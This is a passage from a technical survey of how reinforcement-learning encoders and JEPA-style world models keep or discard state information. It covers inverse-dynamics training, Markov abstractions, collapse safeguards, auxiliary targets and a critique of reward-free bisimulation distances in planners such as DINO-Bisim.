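Rakelly and colleagues also tested the objectives on images, using a simple video game in which a paddle moves left and right to catch falling fruit. An episode ends after one piece of fruit, with a positive reward for a catch and a negative reward for a miss. They recorded 50,000 transitions of random play, trained an encoder with each objective, froze each encoder, and trained a policy on its latent states.

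The paddle cannot influence the fruit. Agents using the inverse encoder learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return than those using the forward encoder. When Rakelly and colleagues trained a decoder to predict the fruit's position from the inverse encoder's latent states, the decoder's error was high.

A second version of the game replaced the paddle with a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets the gripper, so under random play its present state doesn't help predict its next one. A decoder using the state-only encoder's latent states did about as well as chance at telling whether the gripper was open. In both games, the forward encoder worked at least as well as learning a policy directly from the images. With ten randomly drawn coloured circles in the background, the gap between the forward encoder and the others grew, and learning directly from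 images performed poorly.

These results show what each objective allows an encoder to discard, but ordinary training may not discard it. Rakelly and colleagues added a penalty on information to select the most compressed encoder among those that maximized each objective. Without the penalty, an inverse-trained encoder might have kept the fruit by chance. The state-only encoder lost the gripper even without it. The experiments date from 2021 and used a small network on variants of one game, so they give little evidence of how often a large modern encoder would lose such information.

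### A Markov abstraction without reward

*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) combines an inverse model with a second training signal. The aim is an encoder that merges states but preserves the Markov property, so that earlier history adds nothing to predictions made from the current encoded state.

Their definition uses the belief $B(x \mid z)$, the probability that the original state is $x$ given that the latent state is $z$. The abstraction is Markov if also knowing earlier latent states and actions never changes this belief. This is stricter than requiring latent states to be predictable. A constant encoder has perfectly predictable latent states but usually fails the definition, because past actions reveal something about which original state the agent is in.

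An inverse model alone does not ensure the Markov property. Allen and colleagues give a four-state example in which an encoder merges the two middle states. Every pair of successive latent states still identifies the action. But for one action in the merged state, the probability of reaching a particular latent state is 0.5 given only the current latent state, and 1 given the previous step as well.

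Their theorem therefore has two conditions. The first is that the probability of each action, given the states before and after it, is the same whether computed from latent or original states. The second is

$$\frac{P(z' \mid z)}{P(z')} = \frac{P(x' \mid z)}{P(x')}$$

for every original state $x'$ with latent state $z'$. Knowing the present latent state must change the probability of $x'$ by the same factor as that of $z'$. If both conditions hold for every policy that treats merged states alike, the abstraction is Markov.

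To approximate the conditions, Allen and colleagues train two small networks, neither of which needs a reward, together with the encoder. One is the inverse model, and the other is a contrastive classifier that learns to distinguish real pairs of successive latent states from shuffled pairs.

The theorem does cover reward in one sense, because the resulting abstract process has a reward that does not depend on the earlier history. But this reward is an average. If the original reward $R(x)$ depends only on the present state, its expected value in latent state $z$ is

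$$\sum_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} B(x \mid z)\, R(x).$$

The theorem does not require merged states to have the same reward. The position-only robot satisfies both conditions. Its history of positions and moves gives no information about the flag, so if R is clear in 90% of episodes, the belief that it is clear stays at 90%, and the abstract reward for being in R is always the average, +0.8. The robot's abstract problem is Markov, but solving it perfectly does not recover the return lost by leaving out the flag.

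The training loss is stricter than the theorem. Allen and colleagues show that the contrastive classifier encodes a version of the second condition that must hold for each original state separately, not just on average. In the robot example, successive states always have the same flag. If the shuffled pairs mix episodes, 18% of them combine different flags, and the classifier can identify these as false only if the encoder keeps the flag. The loss therefore favours keeping the flag, although the theorem does not require it. It does not favour keeping a light that changes independently at every step, because the light does not help the classifier distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones.

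Allen and colleagues tested their method on noisy images of a 6 × 6 grid. They trained the encoder without rewards, froze it, and then trained an agent to reach a goal square. The agent learned as well as one given its exact coordinates, and so did an agent whose encoder was trained with the inverse loss alone. This experiment cannot show which of the two methods keeps reward information better, because the agent controls only its position and reaching the goal depends only on that position. They suggest reusing such an abstraction for later tasks with different rewards, which is safe as long as merged states have the same reward in the new task.

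### Inverse dynamics in recent world models

Several planners from 2026 add an inverse model to latent prediction. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) trains an encoder on only two errors, in predicting the next latent state and in predicting the action. The second error prevents complete collapse, because if the encoder gave every observation the same latent state, the action predictor could do no better than guess the average action.

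In one test, an agent moved a dot on a white canvas while another dot moved at random. The latent states varied significantly in only two directions, which matched the two coordinates of the controlled dot. The encoder had dropped the randomly moving dot. Keeping it would not have helped to recover the action, and its movement would have increased the prediction error.

A fixed flag, by contrast, adds no prediction error because it never changes, and it does not help recover the action, so the total loss is the same whether the encoder keeps or drops it. Adding the inverse error to the prediction error does not restore the $H(Z_{t+1})$ term that made the forward objective keep the flag. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that other tasks need, and call this "a feature rather than a bug".

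An encoder may poorly capture even things the agent can influence if that influence is indirect. In Push-T, the goal includes the block's orientation. A linear probe, a small model trained on frozen latent states, explained 66% of the variation in that orientation with their encoder and 93% with one trained using SIGReg.

In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from adding an inverse loss. In their simulated task, a small disc pushes one of several small objects into a coloured zone. Random actions change only 0.37% of the image per predictor step, so an encoder can ignore the disc and the objects with little increase in prediction error. LeWorldModel succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials without the inverse loss, and average success rose to 35% with it.

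In control experiments, applying the inverse loss only to the encoder gave 29% success, while applying it only to the predictor gave 1%, so the improvement came from training the encoder. Success was 0.3% when the recorded actions were shuffled, so the encoder needed the true link between actions and images.

The added inverse loss made the objects' positions readable as well as the disc's, even though the action does not determine where the objects are. Strohm and colleagues present this as an empirical finding, and the objective does not guarantee it. The inverse loss therefore recovered some reward information along with control information. Success reached 99% when the disc only had to move to a zone, but fell to 16% on the hard pushing tasks and zero on the hardest. On the medium tasks it was 24%, barely above the 20% that a disc could achieve by always moving in one well-chosen direction.

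*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) splits the latent state into 128 numbers for what the agent controls and 64 for everything else. An inverse loss shapes the first part, and an adversarial loss penalises any information about the action in the second. The planner compares only the first part with the goal.

This works well when the uncontrollable things are irrelevant. With two coloured rectangles added to the images, the planner succeeded in 87% of Push-T trials, against 1% for LeWorldModel. Without the rectangles, it did worse than LeWorldModel, at 78% against 96%. A traffic light would belong in the uncontrollable part, so the planner would ignore its colour even if the encoder kept it.

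Inverse-dynamics training directly preserves control information, but it preserves reward information only when the reward depends on things that help identify the action, or when the encoder happens to keep what the reward depends on anyway. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate loss for the physical state. During training, a small network must predict measured quantities, such as positions and velocities, from two successive latent states, but the planner needs only images.

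They compared this combination with inverse dynamics alone, using three training runs and 50 planning problems per run. Success rose from 94% to 100% in two-room navigation, from 63% to 85% with the two-joint arm, from 83% to 98% on Push-T, and from 85% to 87% when moving a cube. The improvement on all four tasks suggests that inverse dynamics alone left out, or represented poorly, some of the physical detail that planning needed.

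If the network predicts the measurements exactly, the pair of latent states contains enough information to compute any reward that is a function of those measurements. The single latent state that the planner compares with the goal may contain less. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) describes a related method that also ties each latent state separately to measurements of the robot's own body. Both methods use extra labels, and the choice of labels determines which rewards they protect. Liu and colleagues used the full physical state of each simulated task as labels. Such labels would protect information about a lamp beside the table only if they included the lamp.

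## Latent prediction, collapse and the auxiliary target

A measured position or velocity gives the encoder a target that training cannot change. In latent prediction, the encoder produces both the predictor's input latent state and its target, so training can reduce the error by making the target easier to match. Halving every latent state and adjusting the predictor accordingly cuts the squared error to a quarter without improving the predictions, and repeated shrinking ends in collapse.

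In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model on prediction error alone in three simple games. They used probes to test whether the frozen latent states still held the state of the game. They divided each probe's squared error by the error of always guessing the average, so a score of 1 means the probe did no better than that guess. In Pong, the probes averaged 1.06 on the trained encoder and 0.12 on an encoder with random weights, so training had removed information that was available at the start.

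### What the safeguards do

One common safeguard, VICReg, adds two terms that act on each batch of latent states. In the version that Sobal and colleagues (2022) used in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, the variance term for a latent state of $D$ numbers is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\max\left(0,\; \gamma-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)+\epsilon}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. It penalises any number whose spread across the batch falls below the threshold $\gamma$, which rules out the constant encoder. The covariance term penalises correlations between different numbers, so they cannot all carry the same signal.

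SIGReg, the safeguard in LeWorldModel, is stricter. It projects the batch onto many directions and tests whether each projection looks Gaussian. A frozen pretrained encoder, as in DINO-WM, removes the problem because training cannot change the target.

The VICReg and SIGReg terms depend only on the collection of latent states in a batch, not on which image each one came from. They keep the latent states spread out but do not determine which differences between images account for the spread. In LeWorldModel, only the prediction error connects latent states to what the images show.

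### Slow features

Sobal and colleagues found that training on prediction error tends to fill the latent state with features that change slowly. In their dataset, a dot moves around a square, and each action gives its next displacement. The dot appears against a distracting background of random noise or photographs, which changes at every step in one version of the dataset and only between 17-step episodes in the other.

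The experiment trained encoders on a million episodes and used linear probes to recover the dot's position. The encoders trained with VICReg did well when the background noise kept changing but failed when it stayed the same, even after separate tuning for each noise level. A model trained to reconstruct the images worked in both cases unless the background was very bright.

Suppose the encoder copies a few background values into the latent state and ignores the dot, which is the only thing the agent can move. The background values never change within an episode, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged makes no error. They vary widely and independently between episodes, so the variance and covariance terms are also zero. The loss is therefore as low as possible, even though the latent state doesn't represent the dot.

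The same bias can protect a reward that depends on something fixed within each episode, such as the flag in the two-cell example. The rewards at risk are those that depend on features that change quickly.

Four years later, Karmann and colleagues found the same bias in LeWorldModel. In their version of Pong, the agent controls both bats, the ball moves fast and the score changes slowly. The latent state has 192 numbers and the game has only six state variables, not counting velocities, so the latent state was easily large enough to encode the full game state. The probe errors were as follows:

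| Training | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Prediction and inverse dynamics | 1.00 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The default encoder keeps almost everything needed to compute a reward based on the score, but it loses the ball and the bats, so a planner could not plan how to score. Tuning helped in Pong, but in a golf game with several moving obstacles the average error was still 0.76. The paper's own method, MotionJEPA, adds a network to predict an encoding of the difference between two successive images from their latent states. This favours keeping information about whatever moves, without requiring action labels.

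These failures were not visible in the training loss. In a game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, the probe error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000.

Karmann and colleagues also measured the effect on planning. They put a wood texture behind four standard tasks, with a different piece of the texture in each episode. LeWorldModel succeeded in 4% of Push-T trials and 20% on average across the four tasks. Inverse dynamics raised the average to 77%, MotionJEPA to 82%, and the two together to 86%.

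Slowness is only part of the explanation, because features can also help to predict one another. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set of features $S$ with the highest value of

$$I(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ are the values of those features at time $t$. The comparison covers only sets that match the capacity of the latent state. A slow feature scores well because its present value nearly determines its next one. An unpredictable feature can still belong to the best set if it helps to predict the others.

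They tested this with a picture made of two photographs and a light that turned red or green at random. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability $q$ the light determined which one, and otherwise the choice was random. As $q$ rose, probes read the light more accurately, even though its next colour was still equally likely to be red or green.

In another test, Levy and colleagues limited the latent state to three numbers so that two pairs of photographs competed for space in it. When they strengthened the link within one pair, the encoder represented that pair better and the other pair worse, although the other pair had not changed. An encoder may therefore lose the feature that a reward depends on because an unrelated part of the scene became easier to predict. They tested the direction of each effect, but not its size in large models.

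### Adding a target

If prediction and the safeguards against collapse do not specify what the latent state should keep, a designer can add an auxiliary target that does. Yu, Liu and colleagues analyse a model with no separate safeguard in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025). Its encoder $E$ and predictor $T$ train together with a small network $P$, which learns to compute an auxiliary value $p(o)$ from the latent state of each observation $o$. This value could be the reward or any other function of the observation.

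The theorem assumes a deterministic MDP, where action $a$ always leads from $o$ to the same next observation $f(o,a)$. It also assumes that both errors reach zero:

$$T(E(o),a)=E(f(o,a)) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E(o))=p(o) \quad \text{for all } o, a.$$

Then $E$ cannot merge two observations if their auxiliary values differ now, or would differ after the agent took some sequence of actions from both. If it did, $T$ would predict the same latent state for both at each step of any action sequence, and $P$ would have to give two different values for one latent state, which is impossible.

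Yu and colleagues use an iteration much like Dean and Givan's to find the pairs that must stay apart, but it works on pairs instead of blocks. The first round collects every pair with different auxiliary values, and each later round adds any pair that some action turns into a pair already collected.

Suppose a robot moves left or right along a corridor of four cells and stays put if it hits an end wall. The auxiliary value is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. A lamp on the wall stays either on or off for the whole episode.

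| Round | Pairs of cells added | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4, 2 and 4, 3 and 4 | The value now |
| 2 | 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | The value after one step right |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | The value after two steps right |

After three rounds, all four cells must have different latent states, although the auxiliary target has only two values. The process never separates two states that differ only in the lamp, because they have the same auxiliary value after any sequence of actions. The pairs that it never separates form the coarsest bisimulation, with the auxiliary value in place of the reward.

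Changing the target changes what information the encoder keeps. If the value is 1 only in cell 4 with the lamp on, the encoder must keep the lamp. But it may now merge all four cells when the lamp is off, because the value is then 0 wherever the robot goes. That encoder would be useless to someone who later wanted the robot in cell 4 in the dark.

The guarantee specifies which pairs an encoder must separate, but does not require it to merge the rest. An encoder that keeps the lamp can still have zero error even if the target does not depend on the lamp. Yu and colleagues saw compact clusters sometimes spread into large blobs during training, which the theorem allows.

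The theorem also sets no minimum distance between latent states. Suppose the output of $P$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the latent state, and the output of $T$ by at most $K$. If two observations differ in value by $D$ after $k$ steps, their latent states must be at least

$$\frac{D}{L K^k}$$

apart. With $K=2$, each extra step before the difference appears halves this minimum. Distinctions that matter only much later can therefore be very faint, and small prediction errors could hide them.

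### Counting objects

Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on images of zero to eight objects. One action adds an object and the other removes one. All the objects in an episode share a randomly chosen shape and colour, and their positions change at random at every step. The reward is 1 when there are exactly four objects and 0 otherwise. The training data came from random actions.

With the reward as the target, the theorem requires at least nine latent states, one for each count. For instance, three objects and five objects both earn 0, but adding one object leads to a reward only when there are three. The results depended on which errors trained the encoder.

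| What trains the encoder | What the latent states show |
|---|---|
| Prediction and reward | Nine clusters, one per count; a decoder cannot recover shape, colour or position |
| Reward alone | Three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Prediction alone | Complete collapse into one cluster |
| Prediction and a random target of 256 numbers | No grouping by count; a decoder recovers position and some colour and shape |

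The random target was a fixed linear function of the image, so it differed between almost any two images. The encoder, predictor and data were the same as for the reward, but the latent states contained very different information. The reward-trained encoder could also work for a new reward for having seven objects, because that also depends only on the count, but not for a reward for having red objects.

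These results are weaker evidence for the theorem than they first appear. The plots come from the point in training when the clusters were most compact, and the reward-only model needed a lower learning rate to converge. The images also break the assumption of determinism, because the objects' next positions are random.

The next positions are random, so the encoder can reach zero prediction error only by ignoring position. It must also ignore shape and colour, because an image with no objects is completely dark and the next object's appearance cannot be predicted from it. In this world, prediction itself therefore pushes the encoder to drop these details. The random target depends on position, so the prediction error and the target error cannot both be zero. The theorem then does not apply, and the result is a compromise between the two errors.

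Gaps in the recordings also weaken the guarantee. Yu and colleagues prove a version for finite data, which guarantees separation only for pairs that the recorded transitions show to be different. Suppose the recordings of the corridor contain every move except a step right from cell 2. An encoder can then merge cells 1 and 2 with zero error on the data. Its predictor would predict that stepping right from cell 1 changes nothing, so a planner starting there would never find a path to cell 4.

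Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested an auxiliary reward target in a setting where perfect prediction is impossible. The images had a small corner patch that was randomly bright or dark at each step, over a background that moved predictably. The agent earned 1 if its action matched the patch. When latent prediction was trained without the reward target, a probe of the latent states identified the patch 51% of the time, no better than guessing. The latent states had not collapsed, since they still varied in about 40 directions. Increasing their size from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the probe's accuracy only to 56%.

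The probe reached 100% accuracy when the encoder was also trained to predict the reward, and 77% when only 2% of the transitions had reward labels. The target determined what the encoder kept even without the theorem's assumptions, although this experiment also used a small artificial world.

When a representation has limited capacity, an auxiliary target can also affect features outside it. In their two-pair experiment, Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing one photograph. The encoder came to represent that photograph's partner almost as well, and the competing pair less well. They ran each setting only once.

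### When prediction recovers the whole state

An auxiliary target would be unnecessary if prediction and a safeguard were enough to recover the full state. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this can happen with a Gaussian constraint of the kind SIGReg imposes. As *DSReg* (2026) restates the theorem, the true state $s$ must be Gaussian and change according to

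$$s' = \rho s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The best encoder then recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. The same $\rho$ applies to every state variable, so none is slower than another. The theorem thus assumes away the difference in speed that caused the failures with fixed backgrounds.

A rotated state still determines every reward, but the planner may not be able to compute the reward from it. According to *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), Klindt and colleagues prove that latent planning is exact for costs that no rotation changes. Some rotations do change a cost for one particular variable, such as a lamp, so using that cost would require fitting a reward head or finding the rotation.

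Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, give conditions under which the encoder recovers each state variable separately. They model the state as $d$ numbers, each of which changes with its own independent noise. Their training objective minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\phi(z_t \mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big] - \lambda H(z_t).$$

The first term is small when the predictor $p_\phi$ assigns high probability to the next latent state, and the second favours latent states that are spread out. With $\lambda = 1$ and an exact predictor, minimising this loss is the same as maximising Rakelly and colleagues' forward objective, which is sufficient for rewards that depend on the state alone.

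If $\lambda$ is above 1 and two further conditions hold, each number in the latent state is an invertible function of exactly one state variable. Such an encoder merges no states, so it preserves every state reward. The first condition is that the whole state can be recovered from the image. The second is that at least $2d+1$ actions change the transition probabilities differently enough to alter the first and second derivatives of each variable's log probability independently. If the noise is Gaussian, the actions must change both the mean and the variance of each variable's next value.

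The condition on actions excludes many features that matter for reward. For example, it fails for a lamp or traffic light whose behavior the agent cannot influence. The theorem also requires noise, because the derivatives do not exist in a deterministic world. It therefore does not apply to the deterministic problems that Yu and colleagues' theorem covers.

Liu and colleagues tested a practical version on simulated systems with known states. They matched each latent number to a state variable and averaged the rank correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. The score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell from 0.96 to 0.53 as they hid more of the state from the observations.

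Latent states can contain nearly all the information about the true state even when the separate variables are poorly recovered. In one robot task, a decoder explained 98.9% of the variation in the true state from the latent states of an older JEPA model, although the model's matching score was only 0.49 because it mixed the variables together. A reward head could still learn from such a mixture, but distances in it may be a poor guide to the goal. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives an example in which the agent has to move one ball to a target while another ball moves by itself. After training with SIGReg, distances between latent states had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the independent ball's position and almost exactly zero with changes in the controlled ball's position.

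## Bisimulation distances with the reward term removed

The planner's search relies on distances between latent states, so a designer may want to train those distances directly. One possible target is a bisimulation distance, the graded form of bisimulation.

### The on-policy distance

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, analyse a version that Castro introduced in 2020, which compares two states under a fixed policy $\pi$:

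$$d_\pi(s,t) = |r_\pi(s) - r_\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_1\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big).$$

Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the average reward for the policy's action in $s$, and $P_\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of the next state. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Computing it requires a distance between individual states, called the ground distance, which here is $d_\pi$ itself, so the definition is recursive. Two states are far apart if their immediate rewards differ or if they tend to lead to states that are far apart.

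An older version of the distance takes the maximum over all actions instead of averaging under a policy. Averaging is easier when there are many actions, but it makes the distance depend on the policy.

In the robot and flag example, suppose the policy always sends the robot to R. Two states with different flags then give rewards of +1 and −1 at every step, so their distance satisfies $d = 2 + 0.9d$, which gives $d = 20$. Two states with the same flag give the same reward and lead to the same next state, so their distance is 0 wherever the robot stands.

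The policy's value is 10 when R is clear and −10 when it is occupied, a gap of exactly 20. In general, the gap in value between two states is never larger than their distance:

$$|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d_\pi(s,t).$$

The robot moves the same way under both flags, so only the reward term separates them. Under a policy that always goes to L, every reward is 0, so the distance between the flags is also 0. The flag would still matter to a robot that considered going to R.

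### A planner without the reward term

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Invariant Visual Representations for Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models*, deliberately leave out the reward term. They want to stop DINO-WM from failing when the background changes. Their main model, DINO-Bisim, keeps DINO-WM's frozen DINOv2 encoder and adds a second, trainable encoder that compresses each of the 196 patch vectors from 384 numbers to 32. All the patches share one small network, whose first layer has about 99,000 parameters. A first layer that took in all the patches at once would need 19 million.

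A transformer predicts the next latent state from earlier latent states and actions. The planner searches for actions the same way DINO-WM's planner does. It plans five steps ahead, executes the first action and replans.

Two errors train the second encoder and the predictor $T$ together. One is the usual error in predicting the next latent state. The other compares two recorded transitions. If $w$ and $w'$ are the latent states of two observations, and $a$ and $a'$ are the actions recorded there, the bisimulation loss is the average of

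$$\Big(\|w - w'\| - \gamma\,\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\|\Big)^2.$$

The loss is low when the distance between two latent states equals the discounted distance between the latent states predicted to follow them. This is the on-policy distance without its reward term, and with the Wasserstein distance replaced by the distance between a single sampled pair of next states. A memory of up to 1,000 earlier states supplies more pairs to compare.

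Toso and colleagues recognise that an encoder can make this loss zero by giving every state the same latent state. They therefore add variance and covariance terms in the style of VICReg, with one change. DINOv2's features vary most along one direction, the first principal component, and in their maze images this component mostly reflects the background and layout. Ordinary VICReg demands some spread in every direction, so the encoder could keep the background just to meet that demand. After a warm-up with ordinary VICReg, they switch to a variance term that leaves out the first component:

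$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\max\left(0,\; \sigma_{\min} - \sqrt{\lambda_i + \epsilon}\right)^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the minimum spread. The other losses can then shrink the first component without penalty.

This exemption works only if the components stay fixed once found in training. The paper's main text describes a new principal component analysis for each batch. The first component would then always have the most variance, so it would meet the minimum whenever the second did, and the exemption would have no effect. The covariance penalty would also always be zero, because principal components are uncorrelated in the batch that defines them. An appendix instead describes running the analysis only once, which avoids both problems.

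Toso and colleagues argue for dropping the reward term, though they accept that it separates states that evolve similarly but have different rewards, and that this matters for estimating values or transferring policies. They say the term is not fundamental for a reward-free planner, because the transition term already places states that evolve similarly under the same actions close together. Including rewards would require labels for a particular task and tie the encoder to it. *Bisimulation metric for Model Predictive Control* (2024) introduced BS-MPC, the closest earlier planner, which includes a reward predictor.

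### Robustness to new backgrounds

The main test is PointMaze, where the agent pushes a ball through a maze to a target position. All the models trained on 2,000 random trajectories. At test time, Toso and colleagues changed the background's colours in four ways, and in a fifth condition they added moving dots that did not affect the ball. They tested 50 start-goal pairs in each condition. They report degradation, the percentage by which a model's success rate falls from its rate on the original background. A second test used Push-T with only 1,000 training samples.

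| Task and model | Success, original background | Degradation, large colour change | Degradation, large colour gradient | Average degradation, five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 21.5% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 17.1% | 22.0% | 7.8% |
| PointMaze, DINO-Bisim | 78% | −10.3% | 0.0% | −3.1% |
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 48% | 71.0% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
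| Push-T, DINO-Bisim | 36% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 7.8% |

A negative number means that the model did better on the new background. On the original PointMaze background, DINO-Bisim and DINO-WM differ by one trial out of 50. With the large colour gradient, DINO-WM's success falls from 80% to 48%, while DINO-Bisim's stays at 78%, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

On Push-T, the relative figures overstate DINO-Bisim's advantage. Averaged over the five changed conditions, DINO-Bisim succeeds in about 33% of trials and DINO-WM in about 25%. On the original background, DINO-Bisim solves six fewer problems out of 50 than DINO-WM. This could be chance, or its smaller latent state may have lost some useful detail.

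Degradation measures only how much a planner's success changes, so a planner that ignored its camera would get the best possible score, 0%. When Toso and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with SimDINOv2, another pretrained encoder, average degradation was only 3.0%, but success on the original background was 40%. DINO-Bisim does keep what PointMaze needs. Its success on the original background rose from 78% to 94% when it planned 25 steps ahead instead of five, which would be hard to explain if its latent states had lost the ball's position.

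### Every distance becomes zero

These results show that the trained system works for reaching positions. They do not show that the transition term defines a useful equivalence by itself. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two states, and suppose it is finite. Without the reward term,

$$
\begin{aligned}
W_1\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s), P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big) &\le D && \text{(no probability travels farther than } D\text{)},\\
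d_\pi(s,t) = \gamma\, W_1\big(P_\pi(\cdot \mid s), P_\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big) &\le \gamma D && \text{(for every pair of states)},\\
D \le \gamma D \;\;&\Rightarrow\;\; D = 0 && \text{(because } \gamma < 1\text{)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The distance is therefore zero between every two states, including the start and the goal.

The derivation assumes that the ground distance is $d_\pi$. Toso and colleagues do not specify a ground distance in their definition, but the lemma behind their theorem uses $d_\pi$. Their training loss is recursive in the same way, since it compares one latent distance with another. A fixed ground distance, such as the distance between DINOv2 features, would avoid the zero solution. But two scenes with different backgrounds would then be far apart, and Toso and colleagues set out to remove this sensitivity to background.

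Removing the reward term has the same effect as setting every reward to zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no bisimulation distance of this kind can exceed $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero when all rewards are equal. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that, without rewards, merging all states into one is a valid bisimulation. In *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023), Liu, Zang and colleagues prove that identical latent states are then a solution for the training loss. To keep the encoder from collapsing, they add a second loss for reconstructing the latent states of masked images. Dean and Givan's algorithm for exact bisimulation likewise stops with a single block when it has no reward to start from.

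DINO-Bisim's regularizer prevents collapse. The regularizer and the pretrained features must then determine which differences the representation keeps, because the bisimulation loss does not favor positions over backgrounds.

Suppose the latent state is a single number and the predictor is exact. If the number encodes the background colour, two episodes that differ in it by $\delta$ still differ by $\delta$ one step later. The loss for this pair is $((1-\gamma)\delta)^2$, or $0.01\delta^2$ at a discount of 0.9. If the number instead encodes the ball's position, two positions that start $\delta$ apart will have a different gap one step later, and the change is random because it depends on the recorded actions. If the change averages zero and is too small to reverse the order of the positions, the average loss is $0.01\delta^2$ plus 0.81 times the variance of the change, so the loss penalises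 encoding the position more than encoding the background.

Toso and colleagues' plots of three maze states, each under three backgrounds, fit this account. After 50 epochs with ordinary VICReg, the same maze state still had clearly different latent states under different backgrounds. After 40 more epochs with the first component exempt, the latent states for each maze state were closer together. The extra training may have contributed, but the change in the regularizer is the more likely cause.

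The method depends on the first component containing only things the user doesn't care about. Toso and colleagues observed that it mostly contained background for all three pretrained encoders they tried in PointMaze, but caution that this may not be true for other encoders or environments. If a lamp dominated the first component, the regularizer would stop protecting information about the lamp.

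### A guarantee about the latent cost

Toso and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of reward-free bisimulation. It concerns the planning cost $c(w) = \|w - w_g\|^2$, where $w_g$ is the goal latent. Let $J_T(z)$ be the expected discounted sum of this cost over $T$ steps, starting from DINOv2 features $z$ and following the policy $\pi$. The theorem assumes that the encoder's latent distances match the reward-free $d_\pi$ to within $\varepsilon$, and that no latent state is longer than $H$. It then concludes that

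$$|J_T(z) - J_T(z')| \le 8HT\, d_\pi(z,z').$$

They take this to mean that scenes that differ only in background will have similar planning costs. But the planner computes the cost from the latent states, so a detail that the encoder drops cannot affect it. Even a constant encoder satisfies the theorem, because all its costs are equal and all the distances are zero, which reduces the inequality to $0 \le 0$.

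The stated bound covers only the constant encoder. The theorem's assumptions make $d_\pi$ finite, so by the derivation above it is zero everywhere. The proof also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is no larger than $d_\pi(z,z')$, so $\varepsilon$ must be zero too, and no two latent states can differ. Keeping $\varepsilon$ as a separate term in the proof would give a bound of $4HT\varepsilon$ for any encoder. But $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least the greatest distance between two latent states, and the bound would then follow from the size of the latent space alone.

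The bound for the full distance, $|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d_\pi(s,t)$, applies to a reward defined on the original states. For the robot that always goes to R, removing the reward term reduces the distance between the two flags from 20 to 0, but their values still differ by 20. Toso and colleagues describe the factor $T$ in their bound as the drawback of working without reward supervision. A greater drawback is that the theorem no longer constrains any reward outside the latent space.

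### Rewards that rarely vary

The remaining argument for dropping the reward term is empirical. In an appendix, Toso and colleagues report training a reward predictor alongside DINO-Bisim on PointMaze. The predictor's loss fell to nearly zero early in training and stayed there, so they conclude that rewards add little to what the dynamics already provide.

The reward term depends on how much rewards differ between states, so it can be large even when the prediction loss is low. A perfect predictor would have zero loss on two states with very different rewards, but the term would still increase the distance between them.

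The loss could also be low because the reward hardly varies. If one state in a hundred has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, a predictor that always outputs 0.01 has an average squared error just below 0.01, even though it does not distinguish good states from bad ones. Toso and colleagues do not report which reward they used or how often it varied in the random trajectories, so the result fits either explanation. It also comes from a single navigation task, whose objective depends only on position.

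Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong work out how much a rarely varying reward weakens the full distance. When transitions are deterministic, the average distance between two randomly drawn states is

$$\frac{\text{average difference in reward}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If one state in a hundred gives a reward of 1, two random states differ in reward about 2% of the time, so at a discount of 0.9 their average distance is about 0.2. The average distance would be 5 if half the states gave that reward, and it is zero if the policy never reaches a reward, whatever the environment looks like.

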